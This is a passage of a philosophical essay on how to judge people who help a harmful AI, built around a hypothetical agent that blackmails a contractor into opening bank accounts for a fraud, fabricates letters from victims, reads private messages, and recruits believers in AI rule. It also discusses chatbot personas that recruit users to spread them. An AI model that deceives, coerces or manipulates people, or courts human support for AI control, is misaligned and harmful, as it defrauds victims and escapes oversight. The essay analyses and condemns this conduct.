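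Levi thought that such people's guilt grew with their freedom of choice. He would gladly have absolved those who did little harm under extreme coercion. He found people with power over others harder to judge, and thought nobody was entitled to judge the Sonderkommandos. In his view, the Kapos' motives included terror, ideological seduction, imitation of the victor, a desire for even petty power, and a plan to evade orders, so two Kapos could behave alike for opposite reasons.

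Brown argues that Levi judged people in spite of himself. In his first book, Levi described a prisoner he called Henri as cold and cunning, and wrote that he did not want to see him again. Henri was Paul Steinberg, who published a memoir in 1996, after Levi's death. He had been 18 in the camp, four years younger than Levi claimed. Steinberg conceded that Levi was probably right about him, but wondered whether he could have changed Levi's verdict by explaining the circumstances. Levi had known Steinberg in the camp, so someone who has only read a helper's messages should be even more cautious about judging the helper.

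Arendt thought refusing to judge was a mistake. She argued that if only people who were present could judge, there could be no trials and no written history. Someone can also condemn an act without claiming that they would have resisted.

Hannah Arendt rejected obedience as a defence. She argued that children obey, but adults who "obey" a government support it, because its leaders can do nothing unless others carry out their plans. She made an exception for slaves, who are helpless if they refuse. In her view, defendants who say they were only cogs in a machine must still explain why they became cogs and why they stayed. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she applied this to Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps. She argued that even if only bad luck had made him a willing instrument of mass murder, he had carried out the policy and so supported it.

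Levi and Arendt disagree less than they seem to. Levi was most reluctant to judge prisoners whom the SS could kill at any moment, and these prisoners resemble the slaves Arendt exempted. She was writing mainly about officials, many of whom could have withdrawn from public life. They do disagree about the Jewish leaders who ran ghettos under German orders. Arendt criticised them harshly, whereas Levi felt unable to judge Chaim Rumkowski, who ran the Łódź ghetto, but would not absolve him either.

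Arendt is right that a helper's work advances an AI's aim whatever the helper feels, and that we can fairly ask the helper for an explanation. But "support" in her sense includes terrified helpers as well as devoted ones, so it isn't evidence of endorsement. She herself wrote that very few Germans wholeheartedly agreed with the regime's late crimes, but that a great number were willing to commit them. Levi's idea that guilt grows with freedom of choice is a better guide to how harshly to judge a particular helper. The contractor in month 4, who could simply stop work, is much closer to Arendt's officials than to Levi's prisoners.

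### How French courts graded collaborators

After the liberation of France in 1944, the new government wanted courts to replace the lynchings and improvised trials already under way. In *Épurer et punir*, Lochak (2019) cites an estimate that this unofficial purge killed 8,000 to 9,000 people. The official purge had two main kinds of court. Courts of justice dealt with treason, espionage and other dealings with the enemy. Civic chambers dealt with lesser forms of support, which often came down to a person's opinions or associations, as the historian Jean-Marc Berlière explains in an interview with Chemins de mémoire.

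The civic chambers applied a new offence, national indignity. It covered people who had "knowingly aided" Germany or its allies after 16 June 1940, according to the definition quoted in WordDisk's *Indignité nationale*. The punishment, national degradation, took away civic rights but not freedom. The offence was retroactive, but Lochak notes that its defenders justified it as a milder law. Bergère gives these totals for the official purge, in which some people received more than one penalty.

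| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Files opened | 311,263 |
| Cases judged by courts of justice | 57,954 |
| Cases judged by civic chambers | 69,797 |
| Acquittals and discharges | 29,361 |
| Sentences of prison or forced labour | 40,000 |
| Sentences of national degradation | 95,000 |
| Executions, including those ordered by military courts | About 1,500 |

The courts mostly inferred willingness from what people had done. For national indignity, the evidence included acts that normally took some initiative, such as joining a collaborationist organisation, helping to organise its public events, making propaganda, or holding a senior post under Vichy.

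The authorities were stricter with judges who had sat on Vichy's special courts. Lochak reports that France's highest administrative court treated this service as sufficient grounds for a sanction unless the judge could prove he had served under constraint. The courts also gave credit for changing sides. The discharges include 3,184 people whom the civic chambers convicted but spared punishment because of their acts of resistance.

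These judgements are a useful precedent but not a model. Berlière says the verdicts varied greatly with place and date, and a system that punishes opinions can easily punish people who harmed nobody. Many of the sentences also did not last. The number of people in prison for collaboration fell from more than 40,000 in early 1945 to fewer than 1,000 by 1954.

### Where the comparison with an AI fails

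Someone who helps an AI may have no idea of its ultimate aims, whereas people in occupied France knew they were dealing with Nazi Germany, though not everything it planned. A person who joins because the AI promises to end poverty endorses that goal, but may be horrified by the real one.

The French courts were also punishing disloyalty to France. No court recognises treason against humanity, and inventing such a charge would be dangerous because people disagree so widely about what humanity's interests are. The case against the contractor rests on the harm to the fraud's victims.

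The contractor can normally go to the police, whereas in France the police often worked with the occupier, so a frightened person might have nowhere to turn. But the Germans could not read everything people wrote, while an agent with access to someone's phone may read all their messages, so its victim may have to feign loyalty even to close friends. The agent's logs could be much better evidence than the French courts had, but only if investigators can establish that the agent hasn't altered them.

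Arendt's argument that a dictatorship would collapse if enough people withdrew their support is also weaker for an AI, which may be able to replace a reluctant helper with another person or with software. Refusing still keeps the helper from taking part in the wrong, but it may do little to stop it.

### Five tests of willingness

The history suggests five questions to ask about a helper. Each can mislead, so the answers are most useful together.

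*Did the person do more than the AI demanded?* In the summer of 1942, the Germans were demanding that Vichy hand over Jews from the unoccupied zone of France. Vichy's head of government, Pierre Laval, proposed deporting children under 16 with their families, which the Germans had not yet asked for. Doing extra often shows that a person wants the work to succeed, or at least doesn't mind the harm, but a frightened helper may also do extra to be safe. The question can't be answered when the demand has no clear limit, such as an AI agent telling someone to open "as many accounts as possible".

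*Did the person take the initiative?* Helpers who think of new ways to rob people are hard to see as unwilling. However, a helper may suggest a complicated procedure to slow the scheme down, just as some Kapos accepted their posts to evade orders, so one should check whether the idea made the scheme more or less harmful. Bernhard Lösener, a convinced Nazi who advised on Jewish matters, claimed after the war that he had secretly fought the persecution from inside. Such a claim needs support from records made at the time.

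*Did the person recruit others?* Recruiters expose other people to danger, and they often have to argue for the cause. But they may be working for a commission, or the AI may have forced them to recruit so that they would be too guilty to go to the police. Lebovic's *Complicity 4 Our Time* quotes Levi's observation that the Nazis used guilt in this way to bind people to them, leaving "no turning back". It helps to know whether the recruiter wrote the pitch or copied it from the AI.

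An early, detailed report to the police is good evidence that someone helped the AI unwillingly, especially if they took a risk to make it. Silence is much weaker evidence of willingness, because a coerced helper may be ashamed, afraid of arrest, or convinced that the AI is reading everything. A willing helper might also make a vague complaint just to have it on record.

*Did the person continue once the threat ended?* This is the best test of whether they helped out of fear, but it works only if they know the threat has ended. A blackmailer who stops mentioning compromising messages can still release them. A helper may also continue out of habit, or because they fear prosecution for what they have already done.

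People who appear willing on all five tests may still be working only for money. To find out whether they endorse the AI's aims, one should ask what they have given up for them. Someone who works unpaid, donates their savings or quarrels with their family over the cause probably believes in it.

What a person told a trusted friend at the time is better evidence of coercion than what they tell a court later, because anyone facing punishment has a reason to invent duress. Arendt observed that when the trials came, there turned out to be no convinced supporters of the crimes. Feigned enthusiasm is harder to detect, and it may become real. In *The Captive Mind* (1953), the Polish writer Czesław Miłosz described people under communism who hid their real opinions behind a show of loyalty. He thought that after playing the part long enough, some could no longer tell it from their real selves.

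### The contractor in months 4 and 6

| Test | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| More than the agent demanded | No, only the accounts it orders | Apparently, unless it has set a quota for recruits |
| Initiative | Little | Chooses whom to approach and what to tell them |
| Recruiting others | No | Yes |
| Seeking help | No | No |
| Continuing after the threat | Yes | Yes |

In month 4 the contractor is willing but doesn't endorse the agent's aim. They stay for the pay and do only the work they are paid for. They might say they are still being coerced, because the agent has the private messages and could threaten them again at any time. This would be more convincing if they had tried to leave and lost their nerve, or had asked anyone for advice. It isn't convincing at all if they spent the month negotiating a higher fee.

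The contractor's conduct in month 6 points towards endorsement but doesn't prove it. The agent pays them a bonus for recruits, and they may say that AI should be in charge just to attract more. An assessor could find out whether they say the same to their sister, away from any device, and whether they kept recruiting in weeks when the agent paid late. If they did both, they have probably accepted the aim as their own. If they tell their sister that it's all nonsense, they are promoting an aim they don't believe in, which is no better for the people they recruit.

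### People who want machines to take over

Some people who have never dealt with a harmful AI argue openly that machines should succeed us. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a conflict over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" want to build them and "Terrans" want to prevent it. The Cosmists think creating godlike beings would be humanity's greatest achievement, and that the survival of one species matters much less on the scale of the universe. De Garis sympathizes a good deal with them, although he fears the conflict could kill billions of people.

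Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a calmer case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

1. Nobody runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligent systems will follow.
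4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thinks we can choose to see these successors as our offspring and be proud of them, as parents are of children who surpass them. He has also said that change should be voluntary.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have strong moral reasons to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He concludes that if we could create artificial beings with far better lives than ours, we should arrange for our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. His argument doesn't depend on replacement being inevitable.

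Sutton's four steps support a prediction, and each is open to doubt. Governments have sometimes agreed to restrict dangerous technologies, and intelligent people don't always end up with power. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that the outcome is good. Sartre thought the collaborators made that mistaken inference. The comparison with children is also imperfect. Parents usually raise their children to share some of their values, and hardly any would accept being robbed or killed by them.

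Shiller's argument avoids these objections, but it requires the new beings to have good lives, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI has any experiences. If it has none, we would have exchanged billions of lives for machines that can't enjoy anything. Many people also think it is wrong to replace those now alive just because their replacements would have more well-being.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought a person who sided with them would have misunderstood their own situation, because at that point it is reasonable to ask whose side they are on. Defenders of AI succession reply that racists have appealed to loyalty too. The comparison is a fair warning against ignoring the interests of a conscious AI, but it doesn't show that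 we must give way to one, since someone who rejects racism may still defend their own family against attack.

People can hold any of these views without helping a harmful AI. De Garis and Sutton have argued publicly, where others can answer them. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The contractor is on the wrong side of Mill's line in month 6, because they use the argument to get people to open accounts for a fraud.

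Researchers who build more powerful AI in the hope that it will replace us are acting on that hope, and if they impose serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them, we can call that reckless. But they are collaborating with a harmful AI only if one exists and they knowingly serve its plan. A good argument for succession wouldn't excuse the contractor either, because even if AI should one day be in charge, that doesn't justify taking a stranger's savings now.

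### Convictions that an AI has instilled

De Garis and Sutton presumably reached their views over years of thought, whereas the contractor adopted theirs while talking to an agent every day. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes people who seem to have taken up a cause in a similar way.

Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, that people were using to post on behalf of AI "personas", the characters chatbots adopt in conversation. Such accounts became much more common in April 2025, mostly among users of ChatGPT 4o. Typically, a user reported that their AI had "awakened" and then posted a manifesto for it. The user posted less about their earlier interests, and eventually the AI might be writing nearly everything on the account.

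Many users went on to work for the personas. They spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files for recreating a particular persona. They founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights, and posted texts meant to end up in the training data of later models. Users with very different backgrounds took up the same mystical ideas about spirals and recursion. Some were upset to find others posting insights they had thought were their own.

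Lopez believes most cases were harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but that most did not involve psychosis. People who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism seemed more likely to be affected. Lopez formed these impressions from public posts, without interviews or a comparison group, so they are better evidence that the pattern existed than of how common it was or what caused it.

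One commenter objected that the word "parasitic" ignores what the users believed. The commenter argued that users who thought they were helping conscious beings in distress were showing misguided altruism, and that calling them infected is like calling Christianity a text that replicates through its readers. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is happy and means well. Lopez agreed that most of the users acted from altruism, curiosity or other decent motives, but thought the AI had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance.

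Both may be right, because the commenter is explaining why the users acted and Lopez is describing how the relationship affected them. The exchange doesn't settle whether the conviction was the users' own. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt argued that it doesn't matter how people come to identify with a motive. On his view, devoted users endorse the persona's cause even if every idea came from the persona. The manipulation cases discussed earlier make this hard to accept as a full account of blame.

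John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a better test. Roughly, he thinks a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention, and if they can reflect on that process without distortion or self-deception. Many beliefs that come from other people pass this test. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book can usually explain what persuaded them and remain content with how it happened.

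Some of Lopez's users apparently would have failed this test. People who broke away from a persona most often did so because it had told too blatant a lie. This suggests that their devotion depended on trusting it, and that they rejected the cause when they saw how they had come to support it. But the test is difficult to apply to someone whom an AI has taught to dismiss all criticism. Such a person may need weeks away from the AI before their answer is reliable.

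An assessor can use Frankfurt's account to predict what helpers will do and Christman's to judge how far their convictions are their own. The contractor in month 6 may endorse the agent's aim in Frankfurt's sense, and so will probably continue without threats or pay. If the contractor then learns that the agent made up the letters in which victims said they didn't mind losing their money, and is appalled and stops recruiting, the conviction was never fully theirs. If they keep recruiting without concern, they have made it their own. The timing of a change of heart also matters, because anyone can claim one after an arrest.

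## Combining the findings: a formula and its worked results

The contractor does more for the agent in month 6 than in month 4 and may also believe in its aim, so they are more to blame on both counts. Comparisons are harder when one finding increases blame and the other reduces it, as with a frightened helper who did a lot of damage and a devoted one who did hardly any. An assessor then has to decide how much weight to give each finding.

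Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) contains a formula for this. It makes blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for contributing to it, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as an equation:

blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

RF stands for responsibility, BF for the badness of the wrong, CF for contribution and SP for shared purpose. The first term measures blame for helping to bring about something bad, and the second measures blame for wanting it. Because RF appears in both, a person with no responsibility scores zero, however bad the wrong was and whatever they thought of it. That seems right for the engineer who believes in rule by AI but unlocks a server room only out of terror.

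### What goes into each factor

Responsibility (RF) has three parts: how voluntary the help was (V), whether the helper knew they were contributing (Kc), and whether they knew that what they contributed to was wrong (Kw). If any of these is entirely missing, RF is zero. Lepora and Goodin count what a person could and should have known as well as what they did know. Kc is therefore zero for a helper who had no possible way of finding out, but not for one who ignored obvious warning signs.

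Badness measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In one of the book's examples, a man shoots a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife unless he does. The shooting is a worse act than the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame, because he acted freely and the shooter did not. This distinction is useful for judging an AI's helpers. The fraud is just as bad for its victims if the AI behind it is incapable of guilt, so BF doesn't fall.

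The contribution factor combines the features that separate the grades of involvement, such as how late in the chain the help comes and whether the helper can undo it. Another of these features is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the help would be necessary. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent will move some stolen money through the contractor's accounts, a 50 per cent chance that it will use another recruit's, and a 10 per cent chance that it will break into a stranger's. The contractor's help is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.4. A helper who moves more of the money also counts as more central. Lepora and Goodin judge centrality by what the helper could have expected at the time, so the contribution factor doesn't fall if the police freeze the money the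 next day.

CF also includes how the helper responds when the plan runs into trouble. People who have adopted a plan track its progress and adjust it, whereas those who merely accept it follow it exactly, even when they can see that it won't work. If a bank closes an account, the contractor in month 4 waits for instructions, but in month 6 might open another account elsewhere without being asked.

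Shared purpose also comes in degrees, depending on how far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the helper holds them, and how far they guide the helper's actions. Kutz held that complicity requires an intention to take part in a joint project. Lepora and Goodin reply that people can contribute to a group's project without joining the group, as someone does by giving money to a Boy Scout at the door. In their view, sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for it.

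Lepora and Goodin give an example that Soyo_Kim (2025) quotes in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*. A woman secretly drugs her husband so that she can meet her lover, and a doctor who knows this prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. The doctor doesn't care about the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He doesn't share her purpose, yet he is clearly complicit. The contractor in month 4 is in much the same position.

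### The contractor's scores

The scores below use invented numbers to illustrate the formula and don't measure how much blame anyone deserves. V, Kc, Kw and CF run from 0 to 1, and SP from 0 to 10. BF is 10 throughout because every case involves the same fraud. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* leaves open how the three parts of responsibility combine, so the example multiplies them: RF = V × Kc × Kw.

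| Month | RF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In month 1 the contractor does not know they are contributing to a fraud, so Kc is 0 and the total is 0. In month 2 they know what they are doing, so Kc and Kw are both 1, but the blackmail reduces V to 0.3. In month 4 the threat is gone, so V is 1. By month 6 the contractor is choosing recruits, which raises CF to 0.6, and seems to want the agent to succeed, which gives an SP of 6.

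The month 2 score depends almost entirely on how an assessor judges V. With the other numbers fixed, the score is four times V. If a violent former partner would use the messages to find the contractor, the assessor might set V at 0.1, for a total of 0.4. If the messages contain only rude jokes about a former boss, V might be 0.8 and the total 3.2, nearly as high as in month 4. On Frankfurt's stricter view of threats, a contractor who considered the threat calmly and then complied would have a V of 1 and a total of 4. Philosophers have long disagreed about coercion and duress, and with this formula they would disagree about what value between 0 and 1 to give V.

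Multiplying V, Kc and Kw can also reduce a person's blame twice for the same mistake. The careless contractor opened accounts for $150 each and never wondered why anyone would pay so much. Suppose their Kc and Kw are both 0.5, because they should have suspected that the business was a fraud and that they were helping it. Multiplying gives an RF of 0.25 and a total of 1. But the contractor's only mistake was not asking what the accounts were for. If RF were instead the lowest of the three numbers, it would be 0.5 and the total would be 2. Both methods follow the rule that RF is zero when any part is missing.

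The Month 6 total is just as sensitive to the assessor's view of the contractor's mind. If the tests of willingness suggest that the contractor recruits people only for the bonus and thinks the talk of AI rule is nonsense, SP is 0 and the total falls from 12 to 6. If the contractor believes all of it because the agent deceived them for weeks, the formula has no separate term for the deception, so the assessor has to lower V. Lowering V to 0.5 also gives a total of 6. A cynical recruiter and a manipulated believer can therefore get the same score, although few people would think of them in the same way.

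### The believer who does almost nothing

Suppose someone who thinks AI should rule spends a minute telling the agent which local bank branch is least busy. This person knows about the fraud, acts freely and shares the agent's aim as much as the contractor does in month 6, but the information is nearly useless. With a V of 1, a CF of 0.01 and an SP of 6, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 6, for a total of 6.1. The contractor in month 4 scores only 4, even though he or she has opened the accounts through which people are losing their savings.

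This happens because the formula multiplies shared purpose by responsibility but not by badness or contribution. The effect is clearer when only the badness of the wrong changes.

| Badness (BF) | Contractor, month 4 | Believer | Contractor, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6.01 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 6.1 | 12 |
| 100 | 40 | 7 | 66 |

Sharing the aim adds 6 points whether the aim is a petty swindle or a massacre. Those points make up almost all of the contractor's blame in month 6 in the petty case, and about a tenth of it in the terrible case. One would expect approving of a massacre to be much worse than approving of a swindle. *Moral Responsibility for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, which also deals with people who cause harm through others, treats full blame as proportional to the badness of the wrong the person intended and foresaw. On that view, badness should affect both terms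 of the formula.

The second term creates another problem when there is no contribution. If CF is 0, the first term disappears but the second is still 6, so a person who only hopes the agent wins would score higher than one who opens accounts for it. Lepora and Goodin avoid this problem because they don't count involvement as complicity if it could not have an effect. An assessor should therefore use the formula only after checking that the person made at least a potential contribution.

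This precondition removes the worst result but leaves a sudden jump in the score. The sympathiser who stays at home has no score, while one who does the agent a single trivial favour scores just over 6. It is hard to believe that such a small favour could add so much blame. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would object to the precondition because he thinks people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame even if they add nothing to it. But his view doesn't cover the sympathiser at home, who hopes the agent succeeds but takes no part.

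One could repair the formula by letting shared purpose increase the first term instead of adding a second one. For instance, blame could be RF × BF × CF × (1 + s), where s runs from 0 for someone who doesn't share the aim to 1 for someone who shares it completely. With an s of 0.6, the contractor scores 9.6 in month 6 and still 4 in month 4, and the believer scores only 0.16. However, this version assigns very little blame to helpers who would do anything for the agent but happen to have little to offer.

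It seems better to keep the two terms separate than to add them. In month 4, the contractor would then score 4 for helping and 0 for sharing the aim, and the believer would score 0.1 and 6. Separate scores are more useful than a total because the fraud's victims have a far greater complaint against the contractor, but an employer deciding whom to trust with the keys to a server room should worry more about the believer.

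### Whether the numbers add anything

The publisher's abstract of *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the formula a "decision heuristic", an aid to making decisions and not a measuring instrument. Hugo Slim, who works on humanitarian ethics at Oxford, found the framework "a bit clunky" in his review of the book, but thought it would help people work out what sort of predicament they were in.

Others have used the same factors without numbers. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, turn them into a series of questions and apply them to a doctor at a fertility clinic. The clinic advertises extra treatments with little or no good evidence behind them, and its board encourages doctors to offer them routinely. The doctor knows this and works there voluntarily. Most of the treatments need a doctor to provide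 them, so the doctor's contribution is significant. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that the doctor is complicit even without sharing the clinic's commercial aims, and a score seems unlikely to have added much to that analysis.

The contractor's case supports the same conclusion. Month 2 differs from month 4 only in being less voluntary, and month 6 differs from month 4 only in that the contractor contributes more and shares more of the aim, so anyone who has answered the questions can put the months in order without a calculation. Numbers seem necessary only when one person is worse in one respect and better in another, like the paid contractor and the believer, and in those cases the result depends on the scales. If SP had run from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the believer would have had an SP of 3 and a total of 3.1, which is less than the contractor's 4, even though nothing about either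 person would have changed. For the same reason, a score of 12 doesn't mean that the contractor is three times as much to blame in month 6 as in month 4.

The equation does have one advantage over a plain list. It shows which findings can't make up for others. A juror who has heard from dozens of ruined victims may want to blame everyone involved, including a contractor who knew nothing. Because the equation multiplies badness by responsibility, a helper with no responsibility isn't to blame, however great the harm. A list of questions could include a written rule that the inquiry ends if the person couldn't have known or had no real choice.

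The formula's four factors also leave out special duties, which Lepora and Goodin themselves say make a person more to blame. A lifeguard on duty who ignores a drowning swimmer, for example, is more to blame than other bathers who do the same. If a bank's own fraud officer opened the same accounts for the same fee, the officer would score 4, the same as the contractor in month 4, even though the officer's job is to prevent such things.

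### When a wrong is the right choice

Suppose the contractor goes to the police in month 4 and agrees to their request to keep opening accounts for two more weeks so that officers can trace the agent. The contractor still acts freely, knows about the fraud, contributes just as much and doesn't share the agent's aim, so they score 4, the same as if they had stayed for the pay. Yet they are probably doing the right thing if opening the accounts is the only way to stop a much larger fraud.

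Lepora and Goodin would not see this as a mistake in the formula. They say it measures only *pro tanto* blame, which is blame for the contribution itself, before considering any reasons in favor of the act. To judge whether the act was right on balance, they compare the harm of helping with the harm of the alternatives. As Stanbury and colleagues explain, a person found complicit has something to justify, and a good enough justification can clear them.

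The claim that a justified contribution is still a wrong comes partly from the refugee camps around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. More than two million people fled the country, and many settled in camps controlled by the forces that had carried out the genocide. These forces used the refugees as a shield and diverted aid to rebuild their strength. Aid organisations could feed and treat the refugees only by working through them. Lepora and Goodin think that the organisations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, but that giving medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic was still right. They also think that organisations should refuse to take part if the harm of strengthening the militias outweighs the good.

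Lepora and Goodin argue that people who do the best thing available, with good intentions, can still have done wrong. In a passage that Soyo_Kim also quotes, they compare a choice that does 4 units of good and 2 of harm with one that does 1,002 units of good and 1,000 of harm. Both come out at +2, but somebody who sees no difference between them has missed how serious the second one is. It makes a great many people suffer, and the good done to others doesn't cancel what happened to them.

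The opposite objection is that this approach is too permissive. Slim expects it from readers who think nobody should ever be involved with certain regimes or trades. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), Henry Shue accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong whose purpose one doesn't share, but he questions one of the book's main cases. Lepora and Goodin argue that a doctor should treat a torture victim who asks for treatment, even if this makes the doctor complicit in the torture. Shue points out that torture may aim to destroy the victim's ability to make such decisions. In their reply, also called *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin say that refusing treatment on this ground would abandon the victim, and might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child.

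Lepora and Goodin are right that someone who makes a justified contribution still has something to answer for, but "blame" is a misleading name for it. If the contractor opens accounts for the police, for good reasons and with no better option, the contractor is not to blame. But they still have duties to the people who lose money, like the hiker's duty to pay for the cabin door.

These duties begin before any harm is done. In the Rwandan camps, the United Nations refugee agency hired 300 people to improve security but let the camp leadership choose them, and it asked the militias' leaders to list who should get food. Both decisions gave the militias more power. An organisation that regards its help as simply good has little reason to look for a less harmful way of giving it. A contractor who remembers that each account may cost a stranger £15,000 will ask the police whether the bank can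 secretly hold the payments, and will stop on the day the police have what they need.

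## Dividing responsibility between the helper, other people and the machine

The contractor is rarely the only person whose choices led to the fraud. Suppose a user told the agent to make money and then stopped paying attention, and a company had built the agent and tested it before release. When the victims complain, the police can find the contractor within a day because the contractor signed the bank forms. The user may have hidden their identity, the company may say that nobody could have predicted the fraud, and no court can convict the agent. The contractor could then be blamed for everything that went wrong, including things they had no part in.

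### The responsibility gap

Under the usual rule, people who use a machine as its manual describes are responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for. If I leave a candle burning and it sets fire to my house, that's my fault, but if the candle explodes, it's the maker's.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this rule fails for machines that learn. His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

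1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings, so its designers can't predict what it will do on a particular occasion.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error. Its mistakes are part of how it works and needn't be a sign of bad design.
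4. Users often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. So for some of the harm it does, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The lift had adjusted itself to the building, so the manufacturer could not have foreseen or prevented the delay. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so it has to find new rules or accept the gap in responsibility.

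The argument depends on how specific a person's control has to be. An owner who knows that their dog bites is responsible for letting it loose, even if they can't predict which visitor it will bite. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he treats that as separate from responsibility for the delay.

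### Whether the gap can be closed

Many critics reply that someone further up the chain has usually been careless. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. People decide how much to test a machine, whether to release it, and who must answer for it.

This reply has become stronger since 2004. Developers have published many examples of AI agents breaking rules to finish a task, so a company can hardly say that the possibility surprised it. A user who gives an agent access to bank accounts and ignores it for weeks is careless too. But being careless is not the same as committing the fraud, and some developers and users will have taken every reasonable precaution.

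Another reply is that people can take on responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior officer could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues make a related proposal for ordinary users. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her correspondence. Over several weeks it turns down so many meetings that a student loses supervision. She didn't see the individual messages and may have set the agent up carefully, but Baum and colleagues think she still owes the student an answer.

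They call this strict moral answerability. It is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault, and it differs from blame. She may be able to justify what happened or offer an excuse, and if not, she should at least apologise. She is answerable because she had an earlier chance to guard against this kind of harm, when she decided what the agent should and shouldn't do.

This seems right for the person who set the agent to work. It fits the contractor much less well, since the contractor did not choose the agent's goals or limits and could not change them. An explanation also won't return anyone's savings, and Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. They also set aside cases with several agents and several people in charge, where a helper's part is most likely to be overlooked.

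Some responsibility gaps may be tolerable. Matthias describes a NASA technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last bed, involve a serious moral loss whatever one does. Danaher thinks it can be good to let a machine make some of these decisions, so that no human has to carry the burden.

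That view is reasonable in the hospital bed case but poor in the fraud case, where the victims' losses were avoidable and somebody may have profited from them. A user who can keep the proceeds of whatever the agent does, without answering for any of it, has a strong incentive not to check on it. A gap in responsibility is easier to accept when no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm, nobody gained from it, and the victims get their money back.

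In month 1 there may be a gap in blame. If the user and the developer were careful and the contractor had no reason to be suspicious, nobody is to blame for the losses, terrible as they are. By month 4 there is no such gap for the accounts the contractor opens, because the contractor knows what they are for.

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

How responsible people are depends on what they did, what they knew and how freely they acted. Somebody else's guilt doesn't change any of that, so the contractor is no less guilty if the developer turns out to be guilty too. The contractor's share would shrink if every harm came with a fixed amount of blame for people to divide between them, but Michael Zimmerman argued against this view in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985).

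Suppose two bank guards, neither aware of the other, each give the same thieves a copy of the vault key. Either copy would have been enough. Each guard is as guilty as if he had acted alone, and it would be absurd to halve both their sentences. English law doesn't divide guilt this way either. Under an 1861 statute, an accessory may be "tried, indicted, and punished as a principal offender". Kaiserman (2021) quotes this statement of the law on accomplices in *Against Accomplice Liability*, though he wants to abandon that law.

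The vault might instead need two different keys, with each guard supplying one. Zimmerman would still hold both fully responsible. Others would say that each is somewhat less responsible than a guard who supplied both, because he did only part of what the thieves needed. The second guard's guilt doesn't reduce the first guard's share, because the first would have contributed exactly as much if a power cut had opened the second lock. Similarly, Collins and de Haan hold a recruit responsible for only £15,000 of a £3 million loss because of what that recruit did and how closely the recruits were connected, not because the others were guilty too.

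A developer that skipped a safety test may be badly at fault, but this doesn't make the contractor's choice in month 4 any better. The contractor knew about the fraud and opened the accounts anyway. Other people's conduct matters when it changes the helper's situation. For instance, if the developer had advertised the agent as safe for financial work, the contractor would have had a better reason to trust it in month 1.

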